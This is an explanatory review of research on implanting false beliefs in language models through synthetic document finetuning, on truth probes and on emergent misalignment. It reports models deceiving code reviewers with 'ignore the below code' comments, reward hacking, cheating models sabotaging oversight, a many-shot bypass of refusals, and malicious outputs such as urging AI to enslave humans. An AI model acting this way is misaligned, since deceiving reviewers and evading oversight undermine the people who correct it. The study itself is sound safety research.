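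The results are compatible if a model learns to discount a source only when doing so improves its predictions during training. In the first study, the tag perfectly predicted whether a definition was true. A university's name is a much weaker signal on the web, where people attach it to all sorts of claims. Slocum and colleagues also didn't give the model competing documents on the same subject from a different kind of source, and a preference between sources would have the most effect when documents compete.

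A model may respond more to how a text is written than to the names in it. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models group writers with similar features into *personas*, some of which mostly say true things. A model that has learned how careful writers write about medicine and history may be able to predict what they would say about engineering, and so answer truthfully on that subject too. The paper reports evidence for this in language models and in an artificial setting. If this hypothesis is right, a false claim does the most damage when it is written in the style of truthful writers, because the model will then associate it with the persona it uses to answer sincere questions. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, everyday language had a weaker effect, which fits the hypothesis but is not specific enough to count as a test of it.

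Models show clearer preferences between sources when the sources appear in the prompt, the text a model is given to answer. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models conflicting information from invented sources. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but simply repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference.

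*The SMeL Test* (2025) found that no model it tested consistently relied on the trustworthy source when sources in the prompt disagreed. Llama models favoured whichever source came first, by a wide margin, while GPT-4o often favoured the last. Neither study shows how the same models weigh sources during training, when a model rarely sees two conflicting documents side by side. A model's ability to weigh sources in a prompt may have no effect on how training changes its parameters.

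### Documents that announce they are false

Documents that carry a warning show that gap most clearly. Slocum and colleagues began every training document with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also summarised the false story and pointed out which parts were untrue. When asked, the model easily recognised that such documents were untrustworthy. Yet training on them implanted the plausible claims about as well as training on documents without warnings. The warnings weakened belief only in the most absurd claims, such as the one about gravity.

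More conspicuous warnings were no more effective. When one read "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan", the model still came to believe the plausible claims. It also came to believe claims from documents without warnings, even though the original model rated many of those documents as obviously machine-written.

The training loss helps explain why a model can come to believe a claim despite a warning that it is false. The warning takes up one or two sentences, but the several hundred tokens that follow all treat the claim as true. Learning that cakes bake at 450 °F makes those tokens easier to predict. The model could instead learn that cakes bake at 450 °F only in documents with the warning, but training doesn't reward it for making that distinction unless other texts state the true temperature often enough to penalise the mistake. The false law of gravity would disrupt much of what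 the model already knows, which may be why warnings work better there.

Slocum and colleagues prevented the belief from forming by training the model on conversations instead of documents. Each conversation began with an instruction that set out the false facts, said they were false, and told the model to pretend they were true. Once the researchers removed the instruction, the model no longer gave answers based on the false claims, even the plausible ones. Similar instructions in ordinary documents had a weaker effect.

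Slocum and colleagues think the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. A simpler possibility is that the instruction already contained the false facts, so the model could use them without storing them. That can't be the full explanation, because the longer warnings also summarised the false story, and the model still learned the plausible claims from those documents.

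The difference matters for anyone training a model on fiction, propaganda or collections of debunked myths. A preface saying that the contents are false may do little to stop the model from believing them. The experiments suggest that it helps more to give the model another explanation for the text, such as that a character is speaking. If the robot had learned as a language model does, and had gone on to read thousands of pages written as if the visitor's joke were true, even a note saying "the visitor was joking" might not have been enough.

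### Does early learning count for more?

A child who learns something false early may believe it for years. Some artificial networks also show lasting effects of early training. Achille, Rovere and Soatto found that an image classifier that sees only blurred pictures for too long at the start may never become as accurate as one that sees sharp pictures throughout. Ash and Adams found that networks trained first on part of a data set and then on all of it often did worse on new cases than networks trained on all of it from the start. Nikishin and colleagues described a *primacy bias* in reinforcement learning, in which a system that learns from rewards may fit its first experiences too closely and then learn less from later ones. Periodically resetting part of the network helped.

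These results concern how well a network can keep learning. A network may have trouble learning new things without retaining any particular statement from its early training. Most of the evidence on language models is against such retention, since what they learn later tends to interfere with what they learned before.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tested whether a model taught one fact, and then ten others in a fixed order, could still answer questions about the first. The researchers taught the facts either by repeating one statement or by training on varied examples, and ran every combination of the two methods three times for each of 24 first facts.

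| How they taught the first fact | Later facts taught by repetition | Later facts taught by varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% correct | 47.8% correct |
| Varied examples | 7.8% correct | 44.2% correct |

Whether the model retained the first fact depended on how the researchers taught the later facts, and hardly at all on how they taught the first. Training on one repeated sentence seems to disturb a model's other knowledge far more than training on varied text does. The model could stop answering correctly about the first fact even when no later fact contradicted it.

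Even after the model had stopped answering questions about the first fact, however, it typically still assigned the original statement a higher probability than it had before training. If the same holds for falsehoods, a model might stop giving a false answer but retain part of what produced it. A test based only on questions would then overestimate how thoroughly later training had removed the belief.

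When later texts do contradict earlier ones, they sometimes replace the earlier knowledge and sometimes don't. Slocum and colleagues used relatively little new text to replace some of what Llama had learned in pretraining, but its beliefs about gravity were harder to change than its beliefs about the golfer Dustin Johnson's career. Many documents depend directly or indirectly on the ordinary law of gravity, while few mention what Johnson decided in 2022. The strength of the earlier knowledge therefore seems to matter more than the order in which it was learned. A false claim learned early would be hard to replace if thousands of later texts had built on it, and would probably fade if none had.

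This remains an inference, because none of these experiments trained models on the same true and false texts in opposite orders. That comparison would show whether order matters when the amount and variety of text are equal.

Models retain some information about when they learned things. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned a small model on six similar sets of facts about different named entities, one set after another. They then recorded the model's internal activity as it processed questions about those entities. The average activity for each of the six sets lay along a straight line, in the order of training. A simple classifier could tell early entities from late ones with about 90 per cent accuracy, including entities that were not in the classifier's own training data. After further fine-tuning, the model could report when it had learned about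 an entity with about 80 per cent accuracy.

A model's parameters normally don't record who made a claim, but they may roughly record when in training it appeared. A model could in principle use this to prefer the later of two conflicting claims, which would help if the correction came after the falsehood but do harm if it came before.

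## Does a model taught a falsehood believe it, and does it reason from it?

A model that trains on a false statement may learn only to repeat it. A child can likewise recite that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain without thinking to cook pasta for longer there. A model that reasons from a falsehood must also use it when nobody has mentioned it. Errors that a model picks up by accident are hard to study, because researchers seldom know where an error came from or what the model would have answered without it. Some researchers therefore teach a model a falsehood on purpose and compare the changed model with the original.

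### Implanting a belief with documents

The usual way to do this is SDF, the training on machine-written documents that gave Llama its false belief about cakes. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, a post that Anthropic published in April of that year, adapted the method from earlier studies and tested how well it works. For a false belief about baking, it goes like this:

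1. The researchers start with a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. In this one, good bakers preheat the oven to 450 °F and use frozen butter.
2. They reduce the description to a list of key facts.
3. For each fact, a language model lists kinds of document that might mention it, such as textbooks and news articles, and thinks of several specific documents of each kind.
4. The language model writes the documents, then criticises and revises each one to make it more realistic and more consistent with the description.
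5. The researchers fine-tune the target model to predict the text of the documents, just as in pretraining.

Nobody trains the model to answer questions about cakes, so if it later tells a user to preheat the oven to 450 °F, it has carried the claim over from another kind of text.

Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision in step 4 greatly strengthened the belief. In June 2025 they added a correction. A bug had kept the description from the model that wrote the first drafts, so some drafts contradicted it, and revision had mostly been correcting those contradictions. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

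Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku on 40,000 documents per claim, and it came to believe all but the most implausible claims. One of the difficult cases was the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Under that law, doubling the distance between two bodies would cut the pull between them to an eighth, rather than to a quarter as under the real inverse square law. The fine-tuned model used the cube law to solve a physics problem, but when it was shown descriptions of both laws and asked which was more likely to be true, it chose the square law. Asking only one of these questions would have given the wrong idea of what the model believed.

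Wang and colleagues also taught a model false instructions for several dangerous activities, including making a petrol bomb from orange juice, baking soda and mint. The model refused to help when they asked directly. When they bypassed its refusals with a long prompt containing 400 examples, it almost always gave the false instructions instead of the real ones it had learned before.

### Twenty-four falsehoods and three methods

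In October 2025 Slocum and colleagues proposed a measure called *belief depth*, which is how much an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge. A deep belief affects tasks that never mention it, survives criticism, and is represented inside the model much as true statements are. They wrote 24 false claims, grouped into four classes by how much of the model's existing knowledge contradicted them.

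| Class | Example | What the model knows to the contrary |
|---|---|---|
| Events after its training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing |
| Earlier events | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Reports of the real event |
| Subtle technical errors | Children dream in black and white | Specialist knowledge |
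| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Much of basic science |

They implanted the claims one at a time, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, and compared three methods.

The simplest method was prompting. Claude wrote 20 instructions designed to convince the model of the claim, and the researchers used whichever worked best. Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, so its effect ends when the instruction is removed.

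They also edited the parameters directly, with a technique called AlphaEdit. It looks for where a model links a subject to a fact about it, such as "the optimal temperature for baking a cake" to "350 °F", and changes the fact to "450 °F". Each edit covers one short sentence, so they had to break each false story into many sentences.

For synthetic document finetuning (SDF), the researchers mixed in ordinary web pages and started each synthetic document with a special marker, which they did not train the model to predict. Without these precautions, the model tended to bring up the false claim in answers about other subjects. Other researchers have since adopted this version of the method, and *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* describes small adjustments to it.

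### From the oven to the maintenance budget

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model used a claim in three kinds of situation. They gave it practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. They asked about the claim's consequences, such as the safety rules for heat in a commercial bakery. They also asked for Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations built from several guessed quantities.

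One of these questions called for an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, with no mention of temperature. To be misled, the model has to recall the false claim that cakes bake at 450 °F, combine it with its general knowledge that hotter ovens wear out sooner, assume a shorter life for the ovens, and raise its estimate.

Suppose a bakery has four ovens that cost $20,000 each and last ten years at 350 °F. Replacing them costs an average of 4 × $20,000 ÷ 10 = $8,000 a year. If the model wrongly believes that cakes bake at 450 °F, and thinks the ovens last only eight years at that temperature, it gets $10,000. Every step follows from the premises, and a bakery owner who saw only the final figure would have no reason to suspect a mistake about cakes.

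A second language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth better. Both prompting and SDF led the model to use the claims in all three kinds of situation, except for the egregious claims in practical tasks. Direct editing mostly failed. Some effects extended to distantly related topics. For example, a model that had learned the cube law of gravity changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

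The published answers are less clear-cut. One false claim was that Elena Marconi, an invented researcher, discovered in 2018 that financial traders unconsciously favour prices related by the Fibonacci sequence. Slocum and colleagues asked the models to estimate the annual tuition revenue of graduate programmes in the northeastern United States that combine psychology with quantitative finance. The SDF model credited the growth of these programmes partly to the invented discovery and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also cited the discovery but estimated $23 million. The directly edited model did not mention it and estimated $23.4 million.

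One answer from each model can't show how much the false claim changed the estimate. But the prompted model's answer shows that a model can cite a claim and still reach about the same number as a model that ignores it. A judge who looks for signs of the claim in an answer may therefore overestimate how much the model reasoned from it. The SDF model also made mistakes unrelated to the claim. It multiplied 952 students by $64,350 and got $61,281,200, which is $20,000 too high, and it added $12.7 million of research income to an estimate of tuition.

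Even with the precautions, SDF models mentioned the subject of the false claim somewhat more often than the original model. Some of the apparent reasoning may just be this habit. The physics problem is better evidence of reasoning, because the model had to use the cube law in a calculation to get its answer.

### Criticism, debate and long reflection

Prompting and SDF did about equally well until Slocum and colleagues challenged the models. They told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. When they then asked about the 2022 vote in Kansas, the prompted model correctly answered that voters had rejected the amendment, but the SDF model repeated that it had passed by 52 per cent to 48.

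SDF models usually failed to find the error when asked what was wrong with a text based on the false claim, except for the least plausible claims. The model that had solved problems with the cube law of gravity did identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

The researchers also set up debates in which Claude 4 Sonnet had four turns to convince the model that its belief was false, mainly by pointing out contradictions. SDF models mostly kept their beliefs, and often tried to persuade Claude by citing supporting details from the false description. A model trained on a whole story has more such details to cite than one trained on a single sentence. When the researchers presented outside facts that contradicted a claim, the models often replied that the matter required "a nuanced understanding", which let them accept both the claim and the facts. The robot in the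 chronicle example did something similar when it found another meaning for "died".

Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and tried four ways of making it reason for longer. None consistently weakened the model's belief in the claims, and the model changed sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. In one answer, it noted that the common advice is to bake cakes at 350 °F, compared this with the implanted claim of 450 °F, and chose 450 °F. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training does not reward models for questioning their firmest beliefs. The test stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning because the model only repeated itself beyond that. A model that could make good use of more reasoning might be better at rejecting the claims.

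To test whether an SDF model knows the truth and is only pretending to believe the false claim, the researchers compared it with an original model told to pretend that the claim was true. The pretending model reliably gave the false answer to ordinary questions, but did so much less often in scenarios where a false answer would cause real harm. In those scenarios, the SDF model still gave the false answer when the claim concerned earlier events or subtle technical errors. If it had known the truth, it would have had the same reason to stop pretending.

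Evidence was more effective than argument. When Slocum and colleagues staged a web search that appeared to return the full true description, the models' belief in the false claims fell substantially. But a staged search that returned the false description had a comparable effect on the original model, which had never been fine-tuned and knew the truth. The SDF model's change of answer doesn't show that it knew the truth all along, because these models seem inclined to accept whatever a search returns.

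### What truth probes can and can't detect

A model's answers are only indirect evidence of what it represents, so researchers also examine its activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes a statement. A *truth probe* is a simple classifier that uses these activations to predict whether the model represents the statement as true.

Wang and colleagues built theirs from 200 pairs of correct and incorrect translations between Spanish and English. They averaged the activations for the correct translations and for the incorrect ones, and subtracted:

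w = average for true statements − average for false statements

The result, w, is a direction from falsehoods towards truths. For a new statement with activations x, the probe calculates w · x, which measures how far x lies in that direction, and classifies the statement as true if this value is above a threshold. The probe was also about 95 per cent accurate on simple statements about cities and about which of two numbers is larger, so it was detecting something more general than correct translation.

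When Wang and colleagues applied the probe to the implanted claims, it classified many of the false versions as true and many of the true versions as false. Slocum and colleagues used a slightly different kind of probe and got similar results, except for the most egregious claims.

However, the probes also classified the false claims as true when models were merely prompted to accept them, even though those models abandoned the claims as soon as anyone challenged them. An ordinary truth probe apparently can't distinguish a lasting belief from a claim the model accepts only because of an instruction. At best, it detects what the model is treating as true at that moment.

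Slocum and colleagues then trained an *adversarial probe* on examples of implanted falsehoods, labelled as false. A simplified case with only two activations shows why this helps. Suppose the model represents ordinary truths as (1, 0) and ordinary falsehoods as (−1, 0). A probe trained on these needs only the first number to separate them. If SDF moves a false claim to (1, 1), a probe that uses only the first number classifies it as true. A probe that has also been trained on such claims, labelled as false, can learn a different rule, such as subtracting twice the second number from the first, which gives 1 for ordinary truths and −1 for both kinds of falsehood.

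For this experiment the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 facts, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. They implanted some true facts because otherwise the probe could have learned to recognise anything that came from synthetic documents, whether or not it was true.

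The adversarial probe caught most of the false claims, but it missed all the false events dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated earlier. The later events are weak evidence that SDF produces something like real knowledge, because the model had learned nothing that contradicted the false versions. The three earlier events are stronger evidence, because the model had probably trained on accurate reports of them and the probe still found no direction that identified the false versions as false.

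The probe may flag a claim even if the model believes it. Slocum and colleagues found that one adversarial probe relied partly on internal features that respond to hypothetical situations and partly on features that respond to how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that style. Conversely, a more complex classifier might catch a claim that a linear probe misses. Wang and colleagues suggest a stricter test in which the model itself is trained to tell implanted beliefs from real ones, to see whether it still fails.

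### How far the change spreads

If one fact about the world were different, many others would have to be different too. Researchers who edit models call these consequences *ripple effects*. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, no planet could keep a stable orbit, because the slightest disturbance would send it spiralling into its star or drifting away. Anyone who teaches a model this law has to decide whether the Earth still has a 365-day year and, if it does, how to explain that.

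Slocum and colleagues give this as one reason to start from a long description, which can settle such questions in advance. But a long description also makes the results harder to interpret. It includes some of the claim's implications, and the training documents repeat these across thousands of imagined articles and textbooks. A model that correctly states a consequence of a false claim may therefore have inferred it or read it in training. For example, a document about commercial ovens could easily have mentioned that they wear out faster at 450 °F.

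Direct editing provides no such help, and its results were correspondingly poor. Edited models often learned one aspect or consequence of a claim without the rest, partly because the technique handles only short sentences. "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" is short enough, but it does not mention Kansas or abortion. When the researchers added that context, the edit became less precise because it also changed what the model associated with the extra words.

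*What happens when you train models on false facts* used truth probes on two Llama 3 models after SDF to measure related beliefs, which should change along with the implanted one, and control beliefs, which should stay the same. In the 3-billion-parameter model, related beliefs consistently moved in the expected direction, but control beliefs changed as well. The 8-billion-parameter model mostly kept its control beliefs, but its related beliefs did not always move much.

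The smaller model's results therefore need some caution. If training also changes beliefs unrelated to the claim, the related ones may have changed partly because of a general disturbance, without the model working anything out. Two models are also too few to show what happens as size increases. Slocum and colleagues compared many sizes, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, and found that larger models believed the implanted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones, but a model can believe a claim strongly without being good at working out its consequences.

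*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found that the effects of training spread less widely. It used SDF to train models on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. The models expressed different attitudes when asked directly about these subjects, but not when asked loosely related questions, and they behaved the same in practical tasks. Fine-tuning on liberal or conservative conversations had a wider effect, which weakened as the questions moved further from the original subject but still influenced results on a separate task that measured gender bias.

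Differences between the tasks may explain why this seems inconsistent with the smart oven result, where a belief from documents did change what the model produced. A program for an oven needs a temperature, and a model that believes cakes bake at 450 °F has only one sensible number to use. Documents about the gig economy may convince a model that drivers earn very little, but what it then does depends on how much weight it gives to drivers' pay. If its behaviour doesn't change, the model may hold the belief but have no goal that would lead it to act on it. Slocum and colleagues also chose tasks in which the false claim was relevant, so their results show what a model does when a belief matters to the task, but give little indication of how often that happens in ordinary use.

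### Combining facts from separate documents

Suppose one training document states that saints cannot die, and another, on a different subject, mentions that a certain man was a saint. A model can easily conclude that the man is still alive if both sentences appear in its prompt. If they appeared only in training, the model has to recall both without a reminder of either. Drawing the conclusion this way is called *out-of-context reasoning*, because the premises are not in the prompt. Training does little to encourage it directly, since a model can predict the words of each document without drawing the conclusion that follows from the two together.

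In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Claude tends to reward hack, which means earning a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted. The documents contained no examples of reward hacking, but training on them could make a model do it more or less often. If the documents had only brought the idea to mind, we would expect an increase whatever they claimed, so the decrease suggests that the model connected a description of Claude with its own behaviour. Hu and colleagues present the results as preliminary.

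Wang and colleagues used SDF to teach a model that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". They separately prompted the model to hide security holes in the code it wrote for users. The model sometimes applied the claim to the task of deceiving reviewers by adding such comments to its code, which could have made the security holes easier to find. Stating the claim in the prompt also worked, so SDF wasn't necessary in this case.

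Out-of-context reasoning probably fails most often when a conclusion depends on several facts. If a model recalled each of three necessary facts 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would recall all three only about half the time. Writing out the steps should help, because each fact the model recalls becomes part of the text and can prompt the next. The Fermi estimates allowed the model to do this. The loosely related questions about factory farming and the gig economy may have failed because nothing in them prompted the model to recall the documents, though the published summary doesn't establish the cause.

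The bakery budget is only a moderately hard case, because one premise, that heat wears out ovens, is common in ordinary text, and the synthetic documents may already have connected it with the false temperature. A harder test would teach a model two unfamiliar facts in separate sets of documents, with no document mentioning both, and ask only about what follows from the two together.

### Beliefs or a collection of tendencies?

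*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, which repeats some of the experiments by Wang and colleagues, raises a general objection to this research. It argues that language models have a collection of tendencies that resemble belief, rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check, and that the main difficulty is measuring the tendencies that matter.

Wang and colleagues showed the model with the hidden security holes the true and false accounts of how reviewers work. It nearly always recognised that the claim about comments was false, but it still used the claim when writing code. Whether it believed the claim depends on whether we go by its answers or its actions. The model that used the cube law of gravity raises the same problem.

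Some measurements also make beliefs look firmer than they are. Slocum and colleagues left out answers that their judge found ambiguous. If 40 answers in 100 fitted the false claim, 10 fitted the truth and 50 were unclear, the score would be 80 per cent. When asked about recent events, models often declined to answer, saying the event was too recent for them to know about. Fine-tuned models did this about 20 per cent of the time and original models about 50 per cent, so their scores come from different sets of answers.

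Slocum and colleagues chose surprising events from after the end of the training data, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and wrote false versions in which they did not happen. The original model often rated the false version as more plausible even before SDF, so high scores on these claims are due less to SDF than they seem. The researchers had also refined their method on Llama 3.3 70B, the model they used in most of their tests. Some other model families scored about 20 per cent lower on two of the tests.

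Even so, the objection fits some claims much better than others. A model that has learned the false result of the Kansas vote gives the same answer in ordinary conversation, after a warning that it has learned something false, and when an opponent argues the point. Slocum and colleagues trained their models only on English documents, yet the models gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. It would be strange for separate, loosely connected tendencies to agree so often. For a claim like this, "the model believes it" is a short and fairly accurate prediction of what the model will do.

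If a model has been taught that gravity follows a cube law, saying that it believes the law would predict some of its answers and get others wrong, because only some situations lead it to use its knowledge of ordinary physics. Asking whether gravity follows a cube law may be the least useful check, since a direct question prompts the model to compare the claim with everything else it knows. An engineer who got the correct answer might then ask for the pull on a satellite and get a number calculated from the wrong law.

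## What do flawed training signals teach beyond the error itself?

Computer scientists have long told a story about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network correctly sorted the training photographs and a second batch that the researchers had held back. But when the army took new photographs, it did no better than chance. Someone eventually noticed that the pictures with tanks had all been taken on a sunny day and the pictures without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

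The tank story probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions published since 1992, found no original source. The versions differ on the decade, the army, the kind of tank and which pictures were sunny. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin may have started it. In a 2013 email, he recalled hearing a talk about a tank-detecting network some fifty years earlier and suggesting from the audience that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He didn't say that anyone had checked. The project he probably heard about, according to the essay, seems to have corrected its pictures for brightness, so his guess was probably wrong.

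The problem is real, though the essay considers it less serious than the story suggests. One image classifier identified horses by the copyright watermarks on the photographs. In a 2011 study, a program that had learned to recognise cars from one collection of images fell from 57 to 36 per cent accuracy when tested on another. It had learned patterns peculiar to the first collection as well as something about cars.

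### One signal, many rules

"Say yes if there is a tank" and "say yes if the sun is shining" give the same answer for every photograph the network trained on. Both rules have the same training loss, so the training signal can't favour the one the researchers intended. The photographs they held back can't distinguish the rules either, because they came from the same two days. Only a picture for which the rules give different answers, such as one of a tank under a cloudy sky, can show which rule the network learned. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who told the story in 1992, remarked that one could equally well describe such a network as "acting on a different definition" from the start.

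The researchers who taught models false claims about cakes and gravity stated those claims outright in thousands of documents, so they knew what a model would believe if the training worked. Developers more often show a model example answers and leave it to infer the rule. If the examples are flawed, the flaw may be consistent with a much broader rule than the one needed to explain it.

In December 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training on outdated names of birds made language models answer as if they lived in the nineteenth century. A simple calculation shows how a few birds could do that. Suppose a learner considers three kinds of speaker who might have given the training answers:

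- an ordinary modern person, who uses an outdated name one time in a hundred;
- a nineteenth-century writer, who uses one half the time;
- a modern eccentric who is fond of old bird names, and also uses one half the time.

Each outdated name is 50 times as likely to come from the nineteenth-century writer as from the ordinary modern person. After n such names,

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × 50ⁿ

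If the odds on the nineteenth-century writer start at 1 to 10,000, three old bird names raise them to 12.5 to 1. More names don't change the odds between that writer and the eccentric, because both use the old names equally often. A learner that has read many nineteenth-century books and few modern eccentrics will therefore favor the nineteenth-century writer. Training a network doesn't involve this calculation explicitly, but several of the experiments below suggest that a model's earlier learning has a similar influence.

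A model that answers like a nineteenth-century writer may have a false belief about the date, be playing a role, or have acquired a new goal. Each of these would lead it to behave differently in situations that its training did not include.

| Reading | What the model has learned | What would support this reading |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | The year is about 1850 | It gives outdated medical advice even when a patient's life depends on it, and good evidence about the date changes its answers on every subject |
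| Role | The speaker here is a nineteenth-century writer | It gives modern answers when someone asks for another voice, or when playing the part would do real harm |
| Goal | Old ways are worth promoting | It accepts the date and plays any part, but still steers people towards old names and customs |

The test with the patient is based on one that Slocum and colleagues used to distinguish models that believed an implanted claim from models that only pretended to believe it. Resistance to evidence would not rule out a false belief, since some false beliefs also persist despite evidence against them.

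In the bird-name case, it seems most likely that the model is playing a role. Training on a set of bird names is unlikely to have erased everything the model had read about the twentieth century, and nothing about the names suggests a purpose. But a model can also know about antibiotics and not use that knowledge because it believes the year is 1850. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a nineteenth-century persona in one place and as a belief about the century in another.

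People are poor at predicting from a data set how training on it will change a model's behaviour outside the data's subject. Ye and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to make such predictions after seeing examples from 64 data sets. The researchers were right in 63 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing and 86 per cent for a leading language model. Unexpected changes also occur in ordinary product development. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on a data set about business skills, which turned out to make the deployed model more dishonest.

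### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley and colleagues had made their best-known discovery earlier in 2025, and a later version of that paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they collected 6,000 requests for computer code, each followed by an answer with a security flaw, and fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on them. Nothing in the data labelled the code as insecure. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected. They also generated text that said AI should enslave humans, praised the Nazis, and suggested muffins made with antifreeze to a user who was fed up with their husband.

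The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave malicious answers to 20 per cent of a selection of questions unrelated to code and to 5.9 per cent of a larger set. The original model almost never did so. The researchers called the effect *emergent misalignment*, where misalignment means a conflict with the values or intentions of the people the model is supposed to serve. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed the effect only when asked for code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives a rate of about 50 per cent for the more recent GPT-4.1.

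The flawed answers don't have to be code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o at OpenAI on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with 6,000 questions per subject. Every set of wrong answers led the model to give malicious answers on other subjects, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurd advice, perhaps because absurd advice also led to joke answers, which the researchers didn't count as malicious.

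The model's own assessments count against the most obvious false belief it could have learned from this training, that flawed code is good code. When the researchers asked it to rate the security of its code from 1 to 100, it answered 15, and it rated its own alignment at 40. The same group had earlier trained models on examples of choosing a gamble over a guaranteed sum, and those models described their decisions as "bold" and "risk-seeking", although the data contained no such words. In both experiments, training changed what the model did, and the model could describe the change fairly accurately. Some other false belief, such as that machines are superior to people, might explain a few of the answers, but it wouldn't explain the answer involving muffins.

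*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment by Betley and colleagues that gives more evidence that the learner picks up a role. They trained on the same vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course, which largely prevented the malicious answers. A teacher has an innocent reason to write insecure code, so a harmless speaker fits this data just as well as a malicious one.

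Wang and colleagues also trained reasoning models with rewards alone. An automatic grader gave higher scores to wrong answers, and the models became misaligned without ever seeing anyone else's bad advice. A score carries far less information than a written answer, so the researchers suspected that training draws on something already present in the model. Some of these models called themselves a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT" in their written reasoning.

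The team looked for what was already present using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features that people can try to interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they tested 1,000 that had become more active after training on wrong answers. One, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, had an especially strong effect. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. A model trained on insecure code stopped giving malicious answers after further training on about 200 harmless examples.

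*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a similar result with a set of directions found in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing these directions from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent.

These experiments show that training strengthens something the model learned earlier, but calling it a "persona" is the researchers' interpretation. The manipulation would work whether the direction carried a villain's way of speaking or a disposition to do harm. Accounts of the mechanism also differ. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* distinguishes an increase in one direction from a drift back to the model's state before its safety training, and notes that behaviour alone isn't enough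 to tell them apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the model also partly loses the ability to keep different characters distinct.

The same model gives a malicious answer to a question on one attempt and a decent answer on the next, whereas a settled goal of harming people should produce more consistent behavior. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect also varies across questions. They could partly predict where it would appear from the model's internal activity before the harmful training.

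One of OpenAI's experiments is better explained by a changed goal than by a changed role. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks didn't become broadly malicious, but they deceived people more and sabotaged oversight more. Deceiving a supervisor helps a model get away with cheating in a way that praising dictators doesn't. To test whether a model has learned a role or a goal, researchers could give it a long task in which doing harm takes several steps, block the easiest route, and assign it a different character halfway through. If the model found another route to the same harm in its new character, that would be good evidence of a goal.

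### Learning a belief from reactions

The answers in these experiments were bad, but a training signal made of harmless answers can also teach more than its makers intended. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, using a theory from psychotherapy. According to Aaron Beck's cognitive model, a person's core belief about themselves, such as "I am incapable", shapes what they notice, how they explain and react to events, and whether they try.

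The researchers took 173 everyday situations, such as a late bus, and asked GPT-4o to write short reactions to them from the perspective of each of six beliefs: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. This gave about 343 reactions per belief. The situations and questions were the same for all six beliefs, and at most 1.2 per cent of the replies contained words that named a belief. The researchers then fine-tuned ten models, ranging from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on the reactions for one belief at a time.

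The models then took a test written by clinicians, with 96 new situations and six possible replies to each. Wu and colleagues treated the reply with the highest average probability per token as the model's choice. Before training, a model chose the reply that matched a given belief one time in six on average. After training, it chose the reply that matched the trained belief 31 to 41 per cent of the time on questions unlike any in the training, on topics such as general rules for living, what a person remembers and why an event happened.

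The design tests whether models learned a specific belief or only a gloomy tone, which should have made all three negative beliefs more common together. Among replies with the right tone, models chose the trained belief 46 to 52 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for an even split. The exception was training on "unlovable", which made models choose "worthless" replies more often than "unlovable" ones. Training on neutral reactions to the same situations did not produce the effect.

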